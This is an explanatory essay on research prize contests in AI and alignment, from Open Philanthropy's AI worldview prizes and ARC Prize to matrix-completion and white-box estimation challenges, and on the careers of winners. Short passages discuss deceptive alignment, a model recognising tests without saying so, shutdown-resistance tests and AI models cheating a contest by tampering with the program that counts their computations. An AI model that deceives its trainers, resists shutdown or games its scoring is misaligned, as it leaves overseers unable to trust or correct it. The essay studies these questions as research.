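| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape its training |
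| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events give a starting estimate of the risk of AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitation is probably existentially safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Uncertainty about the inputs to a forecast changes the estimate of AI risk |

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. The tournament had ended in October 2022, five months before the contest opened, so the prize was retroactive. Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research, 84 times the prize.

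Readers complained that Open Philanthropy's announcement did not reveal whose beliefs had changed, by how much, or because of which argument. Schukraft replied in the discussion below it that the staff held a range of opinions and that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the panel had looked for the best challenges to its views.

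That reply is candid, but the contest's main result remains unreported. Schukraft could have published the panel's probabilities before and after judging without naming anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped run the AI Alignment Prize, pointed out that readers could not tell which parts of the essays the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. He expected most of the effort on both sides to be wasted.

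Readers also questioned the choice of winners. Bates combined survey answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds. If one forecaster gives 1 percent and another 50 percent, the ordinary average is 25.5 percent, but his method gives about 9 percent. Some readers thought this made the risk look smaller without adding any information. Another reader replied that the method has a good record in forecasting, and that the real mistake was treating the stages of the forecast as independent.

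### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

The essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish is the easiest of the six to compare with later events, because it concerns a price that changes every day. They started from a standard equation in macroeconomics:

*r = ρ + σg*

Here *r* is the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate, *ρ* measures how heavily people discount the future, *g* is economic growth, and *σ* measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady. People who expect to be far richer or dead in a few years have little reason to save, so they lend less and interest rates rise. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *σ* is 1, an increase in growth from 2 to 30 percent raises the real interest rate from 3 to 31 percent.

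At the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. Anyone who believed the second could bet on rising rates. They used a fuller model to calculate how much different beliefs about AI should add to the 30-year rate:

| Probability of transformative AI | Addition to the real rate, in percentage points |
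|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 (the Future Fund's lower threshold) | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 (its own estimate) | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (its upper threshold) | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

Even assuming no prospect of transformative AI, the model predicted a rate of 2.8 percent, which was 1.2 points too high. That error is larger than the effect of the Future Fund's 20 percent estimate. The essay was therefore good evidence that investors did not expect AI within a decade, but weak evidence about what Beckstead believed.

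The bet on rising rates has done well. By August 2026 the 30-year real rate was around 3 percent, near an 18-year high, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). By Chow and colleagues' approximation, a rise of 1.4 points would cut the price of a typical fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 28 percent, and someone who had bet against such a fund would have gained about that much before costs.

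It is much less clear that rates rose for the reason the essay gave. The investors and analysts Robertson quotes mostly point to heavy borrowing by governments and by companies building data centres, not to savers who expect AI to make them rich or kill them. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports an estimate by strategists at the bank ING that AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly through expectations of growth. If the same share applied to the whole 1.4-point rise, AI would have added about 0.3 points, less than the model predicts for a 10 percent chance by 2043.

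Others disagree about the importance of growth. Phillips (2026) notes in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* that, by one measure, expected growth was the main cause of rising yields. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in November. His evidence covers only one week of trading, and he was mainly arguing against the theory that corporate borrowing had pushed up yields.

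A more serious problem for the essay is that good news about AI seems to lower interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner.

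Under the simple theory, this would mean that each release made investors expect slower consumption growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. For example, the gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. A reader of the contest results had suggested in 2023 that optimism about AI could increase the supply of savings and push rates down. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) further complicates the interpretation by finding that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models.

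Chow and colleagues' claim that every mainstream model predicted higher interest rates from transformative AI now looks too strong. Without it, a low rate is much weaker evidence of what investors expect. Researchers still study the question, though. The essay became an academic paper, and Andrews and Farboodi build on its theory. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) explores another reason rates might rise, which is that people may compete for wealth now if it will determine how much AI labour they control later.

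The contest probably influenced the essay somewhat, since the essay tested the Future Fund's own thresholds. Mowshowitz wrote a rebuttal when the essay first appeared, and several readers found the rebuttal more convincing. He regretted not entering it in the contest.

### Evolution and deceptive alignment

The other first prize went to Pope's essay on the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this often point to human evolution, in which brains changed slowly and then human abilities grew very quickly. Pope argued that the leap came when people began passing knowledge from one generation to the next, and that AI training has no similar bottleneck to remove. He also considered two ways AI might still improve suddenly, and thought people could manage both. A critic replied that the fear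 was about systems at or above human level, which can reflect on their training and deceive people, and that 2023 methods did not produce such systems.

AI abilities have since grown very quickly in mathematics, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. This does not refute Pope's main argument, because he denied only that evolution was a reason to expect a leap. Whether people could manage such a leap, as he claimed, is still an open question. The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues found low failure rates, which is mildly encouraging, but they used recordings of ordinary work, not systems with a strong reason to resist.

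Wheaton's claim is harder to assess. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue different goals later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, an ability that a deceptive model would need. But a model can recognise a test without having a hidden goal, and Wheaton's figure of under 1 percent was for how often ordinary training would produce such a goal.

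## Contests that turned a conceptual question into a checkable one

The Future Fund asked its questions about AI risk directly and used its own beliefs to decide who won. Other sponsors have replaced the question they care about with a narrower one before opening a contest, so that they can use a test or a proof to determine who has answered it. This makes entries easier to judge, but the answer is only useful if the narrower question is still relevant to the original one.

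### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Language models usually improve as developers give them more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2022 a group of researchers wanted to know where training a model to predict text makes it behave in ways people don't want, and whether the problem gets worse as models grow. They set up the Inverse Scaling Prize to collect tasks on which larger models perform worse than smaller ones.

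*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest in which each entrant submitted a set of questions with correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and graphs of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models performed on it. The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000, depending on the strength and importance of the results. After the first of two rounds, entrants received reviewers' comments and results from other models, and could then submit an improved version.

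The organisers received more than 80 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, but decided that no task met the criteria for a higher prize. A graph could show that performance fell as models grew, but reviewers still had to judge whether the failure mattered outside the contest. Many of the winning tasks were short and artificial. In one, a model had to finish a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models more often gave the usual ending because they had memorised the saying better.

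In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. Only four tasks still showed performance falling as model size increased. On six, performance fell and then rose, and on one it only rose. They attribute the U-shape to a "distractor" task that medium-sized models do instead of the real one.

For example, a question might ask which of two animals is *not* a dog. Suppose a model knows the relevant fact with probability *k* and notices the "not" with probability *n*. If it doesn't know the fact, it guesses. If it knows the fact but misses the "not", it picks the wrong animal. Then

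*accuracy = ½(1 − k) + kn = ½ + k(n − ½)*

As long as *n* is below one half, more knowledge (a higher *k*) lowers the model's score. In an invented example, a small model with *k* = 0.1 and *n* = 0.1 scores 46 percent, a medium one with *k* = 0.8 and *n* = 0.2 scores 26 percent, and a large one with *k* = 0.95 and *n* = 0.9 scores 88 percent. Contest results that covered only the small and medium models would show inverse scaling.

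The winning tasks were therefore real failures, but most of them did not show a lasting conflict between model size and what people want. According to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), models with up to 10 billion parameters still beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, averaging 66.1 percent on those problems compared with 41.5 percent for the large models. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the 115 problems were selected for the small models' better performance.

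### Puzzles as a test for new ideas

The ARC Prize started from a broader question, whether AI can reach general intelligence by scaling up existing methods or needs new ideas. The prize is named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, and is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. Chollet thought that developers could make a system skilled at a familiar task by giving it enough training data, so he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns something new.

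Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed outline with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. In the first contest, in 2020, 913 teams competed for $20,000. The winning program solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by trying enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations.

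In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in prizes. They reserved $600,000 for the first team to reach 85 percent. They also gave separate awards for papers, so an entrant with a good idea did not need a high score. These figures come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) for the first two years and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for the third:

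| Year | Teams | Papers | Best score on the hidden puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,430 | 47 | 53.5% (ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles) |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 90 | 24% (ARC-AGI-2, a harder set) |
| 2026 | 8,466, in two competitions | 708 | 91.25% (ARC-AGI-2) |

The breakthrough of 2024 was test-time training, in which a program briefly trains its model on a puzzle's examples and altered copies of them before answering the puzzle. Nobody reached 85 percent, and the organisers wrote in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that this was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

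Within weeks, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on another hidden set of the original puzzles, using far more computing than the contest allowed. o3 reasoned at length before answering, a method OpenAI had developed independently of the contest. The organisers had good evidence about open programs running within their limits, but not about what a large company could do. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) they concluded that progress had required more than scaling up the older approach, and the puzzles had helped them recognise the new idea.

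### Scores and papers

In 2025 the score prizes came to $50,000 and the paper prizes to $87,500, going by the list in ARC Prize (2025). The best paper earned $50,000, twice as much as the best score. That paper, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, described the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and improves an answer in repeated passes. It works with three lists of numbers: the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*. In each round, one small network *f* first updates the notes several times and then revises the answer:

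*z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times*

*y ← f(y, z)*

The model does this for up to 16 rounds, so it can correct an early mistake without a large network. It solved 45 percent of the original puzzles but only 8 percent of the harder set, which was a third of the winning score.

The third-place paper, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, went further with a 76,000-parameter network that learns only from the puzzle it is solving, by searching for the shortest description of the examples. It solved 20 percent of the original puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each with an ordinary graphics card.

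NVIDIA's team, NVARC, won the score competition by training a 4-billion-parameter model on artificial puzzles and adding test-time training. Its program also included components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, so the paper's idea also helped raise the top score. Jolicoeur-Martineau had built on an earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The organisers found so many strong papers that they added five runner-up prizes (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

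Case and Danger's later paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, shows that the two tracks measure different things. It describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC's program. ARC Prize rules require official competitors to publish their methods, so Case and Danger could combine their program with NVARC's. Together, the programs scored 31.53 percent. This was far below the winning score in 2026, but it shows that a symbolic program can add something to a neural one.

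### What happened when the puzzles fell

By December 2025 the organisers thought reaching 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, while matching human efficiency still required new ideas. They also suspected that models had learned the puzzles' format. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning without being told the colour code. The hidden puzzles were new, but they resembled the public ones closely enough for a well-trained model to benefit.

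The organisers were right about the engineering. On 4 December 2026 they announced that four teams had scored above 85 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the first Grand Prize winner. According to Faisal, Chen received roughly $450,000 across the score and paper tracks.

A third set, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come with no stated rules or goal. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more moves than a first-time human player. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.51 percent in March 2026 to 7.78 percent in July. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

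These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI tripled an earlier model's score by letting it keep its reasoning between moves and condense its history, as it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The December results show how much this still matters:

| Model | Standard setup | With an adapter for the provider's own system |
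|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

No contestant has won the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3, although the best open entry scored 72.56 percent. The first paper prize of 2026 went to Alexis Fox and colleagues, who gave a model a complete record of its moves and let it search the record with code.

The organisers have not concluded from a 91 percent score that AI is generally intelligent. They are designing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether a system can invent ideas instead of applying known ones. In 2024 Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI. No single benchmark can show that this has happened, because its designers may always think of another such task. Each version has a clear criterion,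 but the organisers still decide what it leaves out and what to test next.

### The matrix completion prizes

Alignment researchers have also tried extracting small mathematical problems from their theories. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, which had run the contest on eliciting latent knowledge the year before, offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems from its research. Both concern positive semidefinite matrices, which are square tables of numbers *M* such that *vᵀMv* is never negative for any vector *v*. Every table of correlations has this property.

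The first problem in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* starts with *m* known entries of an *n* × *n* table, including the whole diagonal. To win, a solver had to either find an algorithm that decides, in time roughly proportional to *nm*, whether the missing entries can be filled in to make the table positive semidefinite, or prove that this is at least as hard as certain standard problems.

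An example with four variables shows why the missing entries matter. If the correlations between A and B, B and C, and C and D are all 0.9, the correlation between A and D must be at least 4 × 0.9³ − 3 × 0.9 = 0.216. If the table lists it as −0.9, no values for the two missing correlations, A with C and B with D, can make the table consistent, although no single entry looks wrong. With *n* = 1,000 variables and *m* = 10,000 known entries, *nm* is 10 million, whereas standard methods for checking even a complete table take on the order of a billion steps.

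Nobody solved either problem completely. Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial awards of $500, one for solving a related problem, one for an analysis and one for connecting the question to a known mathematical quantity. The organisers mainly learned that the problems were hard and that they had probably not overlooked a simple solution.

The hard part was the Alignment Research Center's requirement that the running time grow only with the logarithm of 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the permitted error. Reducing *ε* from 0.01 to 0.0001 would double such a time, while a time proportional to 1/*ε* would grow a hundredfold. An organiser came to suspect that the logarithmic version of the first problem was impossible, and in an update to *Prizes for matrix completion problems* advised people not to start on it. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to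 Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) gives solutions with the weaker polynomial dependence, which the organisers had expected to be possible.

### A $500 question about natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell study whether different minds that observe the same world will form the same concepts. If so, people might be able to find human concepts inside an AI model. Wentworth and Lorell work with "natural latents", hidden variables that summarise what several observations have in common.

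A bathroom's temperature affects both the fog on the mirror and the goose pimples on someone's skin. Somebody who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the mirror from looking at the skin. Somebody who has seen either the mirror or the skin learns almost nothing more about the temperature from looking at the other. But neither observation reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a "stochastic" natural latent. A coarser variable, such as whether the room is warm enough to fog the mirror, may be a "deterministic" one, meaning that either observation almost settles it.

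In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. Let *I(A;B|C)* be the information, in bits, that *A* gives about *B* to someone who already knows *C*, and let *H(A|B)* be the uncertainty about *A* that remains after learning *B*. Suppose that two observations *X* and *Y* have a latent *Λ* for which

*I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε, I(X;Λ|Y) ≤ ε and I(Y;Λ|X) ≤ ε*

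The conjecture is that there must also be a latent *Λ′* for which

*I(X;Y|Λ′) ≤ cε, H(Λ′|X) ≤ cε and H(Λ′|Y) ≤ cε*

where *c* is a modest constant that works for every *X* and *Y*. Wentworth and Lorell would have accepted 2 or 3, and kept the right to decide about anything much larger.

They spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. In August 2025 they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected it to support nearly all their later work on natural latents. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen then studied the proof, hoping to improve it. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They could not repair the proof, but when they compared total errors in numerical searches, a *c* of about 1.82 was always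 large enough. In January 2026 they suggested that an automated prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

Getting a proof took seven months. In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with AI models, Lorell published a Lean proof of a version of the conjecture that compares total errors, with a constant of 1,771. The proof also settled a version that another researcher had independently written in Lean beforehand, which was good evidence that Lorell had stated the intended theorem.

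A constant of 1,771 is too large for most purposes. If *X* and *Y* are yes-or-no variables, a latent that never changes already has a total error of at most 1 bit, so Lorell's guarantee adds nothing unless the original total error is below about 0.0006 bits. Other people used AI models to lower the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one produced a Lean proof that it cannot be less than 1.948. When a researcher wanted to control the errors separately, Claude found a counterexample to the exact version he had in mind.

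The result has helped the wider programme less than its authors expected in 2025. It shows that they can in principle use the simpler, deterministic definition without losing generality, but Lorell considered the proof too ugly to write out in prose and still wanted a simpler one with a smaller constant. One person who extended the result wrote that he had enjoyed the challenge but didn't think the problem was particularly important to the broader research agenda. Wentworth and Lorell had already rewritten their main paper around deterministic latents in September 2025, without waiting for the correct proof.

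### Scoring estimates of a network's behaviour

The Alignment Research Center ultimately wants to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing the system on many inputs may miss that situation, so the center hopes to calculate a network's behaviour from its parameters. As a step toward this, its 2026 contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, starts with a much simpler problem. Contestants submit algorithms that estimate the average output, over random inputs, of a network whose parameters are also random. The algorithm with the smallest average squared error within a computing limit wins, and the prizes total at least $100,000.

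The calculation is easy for a single unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. If the input is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*, the average output is exactly

*σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.40σ*

Estimating it from 10,000 samples typically gives an error of about 0.006*σ*. In a network with several layers, the inputs to later layers are no longer exactly normal, and the errors in such formulas build up. The center's existing methods beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as networks get deeper.

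The Alignment Research Center encourages contestants to use AI, partly because models are good at raising a well-defined score. It also warns that models could cheat by tampering with the program that counts their computations. A low error may also come from careful tuning that teaches the center nothing about trained networks. The center therefore set aside $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that most improves its understanding. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it chooses the winner at its discretion and is less interested in rewarding heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque AI-optimised code.

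## What the winners of the alignment contests did before and after

The sponsors of the alignment contests hoped to find people as well as ideas. A contest that produced no lasting idea could still have been worth its cost if it brought a few good researchers into the field.

The announcements of the AI Alignment Prize, the contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and AI Alignment Awards name 55 people, excluding honourable mentions and retroactive prizes. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, was ineligible. The other 54 include 14 winners of the AI Alignment Prize, 33 of the ELK contest and ten of AI Alignment Awards. Three people won in two contests.

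### Who already had a research job

The AI Alignment Prize has the best records because its organisers, Mowshowitz and colleagues, gave the winners' affiliations in the first two rounds.

| Position when they won | Winners | Money |
|---|---|---|
| At a research institute, university or AI company | 8 | $40,000 |
| Graduate student | 1 | $10,000 |
| Unaffiliated | 3 | $5,000 |
| Not stated | 2 | $5,000 |

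Two thirds of the prize money went to people who already had research posts, at places such as MIRI, the Foundational Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The three unaffiliated winners, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Alex Zhu, together received one twelfth.

The money was also concentrated among repeat winners. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each won in three rounds and Alexander Turner in two. If Garrabrant split his joint award with Abram Demski equally, these three received $34,250, or 57 percent of the total, and Garrabrant received the most, $12,750 over 14 months. One reader of the final announcement by Mowshowitz and Slepnev thought prizes might work if a productive researcher could expect to live on them, and this one paid far less than that. Another suggestion was to split the prize into one part for prestige and another to pay people without funding,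 minus any salary or grant they had already received for the work.

The winners of the other two contests are harder to sort. The Alignment Research Center's list of winners groups them by approach and doesn't give their positions. Few people won in more than one contest. Among those who did, Maxwell won in 2018 and in the ELK contest four years later, and Demski won in January 2019 and in the ELK contest. Thane Ruthenis won in the ELK contest and then took the top award for goal misgeneralization in 2023.

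### An argument about spare time

When the AI Alignment Prize ended in January 2019, a LessWrong employee looked back over its 17 awards (he counted 16). As far as he could see, no winner had a full-time project unrelated to alignment, and all of them either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention. He hadn't entered because he had a job to do. He suggested smaller prizes for good efforts that did not succeed.

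Turner replied that he was an exception. When he wrote the posts that won in the third round (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), he was doing research on computational molecule design and finishing his coursework. He had no research funding during the school year and spent part of his time as a teaching assistant. He called whitelisting his "secret research" and thought about it on walks, in the shower and in class when he was bored.

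He had expected the second post's problem to deserve a whole summer, but he worked on it during a flight from Amsterdam to Portland and found the solution after about five hours. He then spent three hours formalising it and five making it presentable. Vladimir Slepnev, one of the organisers, wrote that he had got into the subject in a similar way, by thinking about it for fun.

Turner's reply shows that someone with other duties could win, but he was an unusually committed student. He suggested surveying the applicants in case his experience was not typical, but nobody surveyed them.

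### Where some of the winners went

At least eight of the 54 winners were still active in AI research two or more years after their first win, if a later winning contest entry counts as activity.

| Winner | First award | Background at the time | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Marks | ELK, 2022 | Doctoral student in mathematics | Leads a safety research team at Anthropic |
| Adam Jermyn | ELK, 2022 | Astrophysicist | Technical staff at Anthropic |
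| Jacob Hilton | ELK, 2022 | Researcher on language models | Vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center |
| Elliott Thornley | Shutdown problem, 2023 | Philosopher | Experiments on training shutdownable agents, 2026 |
| Alexander Turner | AI Alignment Prize, 2018 | Graduate student | Tests of his side-effects method, 2020 |
| Ryan Carey | AI Alignment Prize, 2019 | Not stated | A paper on human control of AI, 2023 |
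| John Maxwell | AI Alignment Prize, 2018 | Unaffiliated | An ELK award, 2022 |
| Abram Demski | AI Alignment Prize, 2019 | Researcher at MIRI | An ELK award, 2022 |

At least eight winners stayed, and the share may be far higher. Someone would have to look up the other 46 one by one to find out.

Marks moved the furthest from his original field. He was a doctoral student at Harvard when he won his ELK prize, and his web page *Samuel Marks* gives his subject as *p*-adic Hodge theory, an area of number theory. He completed his doctorate in May 2023 and then became a postdoctoral researcher studying the inner workings of language models. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, he now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which works on honesty and on auditing models for misalignment.

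A few months after winning, Marks joined the summer 2022 cohort of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The 31 fellows had five weeks of online training and eight weeks of supervised research in Berkeley, and their mentors included people from the Alignment Research Center. The award may have helped him get a place, or his interest in alignment may have led him to both the contest and MATS. MATS seems at least as likely as the prize money to have changed his career.

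Jermyn won jointly with Nicholas Schiefer. He was a research fellow at the Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022, according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*, and studied how stars evolve. He then became an independent researcher on AI interpretability and safety, and the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. He left astrophysics in the year he won. The prize might have encouraged the move, or he might have entered because he was already planning to leave.

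Kosoy was one of the established researchers, already at MIRI with her own research programme. In the 2019 discussion, someone who was evidently Kosoy offered to mentor newcomers to that programme for about four hours a week. The prize did not bring her into the field, but it may have made it easier for others to join her.

The Alignment Research Center awarded $10,000 to "P", who asked to remain anonymous and cannot be traced. Winners who left the field are also harder to find than those who stayed. People seldom announce that they are leaving, so the lack of known departures doesn't show that everyone stayed.

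### What the winners credited to the prize

Garrabrant made the strongest claim for the prize. He wrote that it got him to finish his Goodhart post and start writing publicly, and that it "caused the other posts" he had written since. If he is right, the first award helped produce at least some of the work that won him $4,000 in the second round. He was already doing research at MIRI, so the change was that more of it became public.

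Kosoy also said the prize led her to write her essay, but concluded that writing it would have been the right decision anyway. Another participant in the discussion considered writing more to try for the money but did no extra work.

Several winners valued attention more than cash. Someone, evidently Maxwell, wrote after the first round that comments offering a different perspective could be almost more rewarding than money. Tom Everitt, who shared the top award in the second round, found winning inspiring and agreed with Maxwell that recognition mattered more than the money.

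The choice of winners could also affect who entered next. The amateur who began working on alignment during the second round had paid no attention to the original rules, but he took notice when he saw the list of winners, possibly because he had once argued with one of them on LessWrong and considered them an equal. An unaffiliated winner may therefore attract people who would be put off if all the winners were professional researchers.

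These statements are useful but come from people with reason to be kind to the organisers. They are mostly about a particular essay or a habit of writing. None of these winners credited the prize with their decision to work on alignment.

### Why staying in the field is weak evidence

Judges choose able and interested people, who are likely to stay in the field whether or not they win. Suppose 100 people enter a contest, and winning has no effect on whether anyone stays. Twenty are committed to the subject, and of these, 50 percent win and 90 percent stay. Of the other 80, 5 percent win and 20 percent stay. Seventy percent of the winners would still stay, compared with only 28 percent of the losers.

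Thornley ended his contest entry by promising to keep investigating preferential gaps. He wrote this before he knew he had won. He has kept the promise, but he might well have done so without the $16,000 prize.

A better test would compare winners with people who only just missed. The ELK contest awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, and the two groups were probably much alike. But the Alignment Research Center's announcement does not identify the honourable mentions, so the Center would have to make the comparison itself. The numbers are also small. If 60 percent of the prize winners and 50 percent of the honourable mentions stayed in the field, the margin of error on the ten-point gap would be about 26 points either way.

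AI companies also hired many more safety researchers after 2022, and a mathematician or physicist interested in alignment had far more places to work than in 2018. The ELK winners' later success may partly reflect when they won.

### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

Economists have made the missing comparison for a much more famous award, the Fields Medal in mathematics, which goes every four years to a few people no older than about 40. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared 47 medalists with 43 mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not the medal. They chose the 43 from a pool of 86 such prizewinners, keeping those whose work from their eligible years had attracted the most citations per year.

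The comparison is reasonable because luck partly decides who gets a Fields Medal. Oded Schramm, for example, missed the birth-date cutoff for the 2002 medals by about three weeks, and his younger collaborator Wendelin Werner won one in 2006. Borjas and Doran then calculated, in simplified form,

*effect = (medallists after − medallists before) − (contenders after − contenders before)*

Subtracting the contenders' change removes the usual effects of aging on top mathematicians. Before 40, both groups published about 3.4 papers a year. Afterwards the medallists published 1.2 fewer a year than the contenders, and a model that also adjusted for age, period and individual differences put the effect at about 1.4. The medallists' output fell by roughly 24 percent. Their papers also attracted fewer citations, and they took on slightly fewer students.

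About half of the fall came from trying unfamiliar subjects. Before the medal year, about 5 percent of each group's papers were far from their authors' usual fields. Afterwards the share rose to 10 percent for contenders and 25 percent for medallists. Borjas and Doran estimated that the medal led to about 0.6 more papers a year in distant fields and that each took an extra 0.2 years to prepare, which adds up to 12 percent of a working year.

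Changing fields isn't necessarily a loss. David Mumford, for instance, moved from pure mathematics to the mathematics of vision, where few people of his ability were working. In a count of papers, such a move would show up mainly as a decline.

Borjas and Doran's result for Fields medallists is a poor guide to what a first $5,000 award does to a student. A Fields Medal comes with only $15,000, but it brings job offers and enough prestige that medallists no longer need to prove their ability, which left them freer to do something other than research. A newcomer to alignment still has to find a post, and an award may help her get one, which would give her more time for research. Borjas and Doran warn that prizes in other fields may have different effects, and cite a study in which winners of economics' John Bates Clark Medal became more productive.

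### Topics after a prize

A prize might also influence people who did not win it. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, linked 405 prizes to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years before the prize.

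Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40 percent more papers than the matched ones and attracted 37 percent more new researchers. Almost half of these newcomers were at the start of their careers. Sixty percent of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches, so the growth did not depend on a few exceptional topics. In a subset with funding records from the US National Institutes of Health, grants did not explain the difference.

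Prize money was associated with 1.9 percent more growth in citations, while prizes restricted to one discipline were associated with 5.3 percent more. Growth was also faster when the winner had recently started working on the topic. If the same held for alignment, sponsors would do better to reward new ideas within a specialised field than to offer more money.

Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal. A committee may recognise a breakthrough before it affects a topic's publication figures, in which case the topic would have grown without the prize. The method also links a prize to every topic the winner had published on often enough, roughly four per award, even if the committee had only one in mind.

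The study covered prizes known well enough to appear on Wikipedia, which went to scientists with at least ten papers on a topic. Most outsiders had never heard of the alignment contests, which often rewarded a first attempt at a little-studied problem. Growth in such a small field may depend on whether two or three people can find paid work in it.
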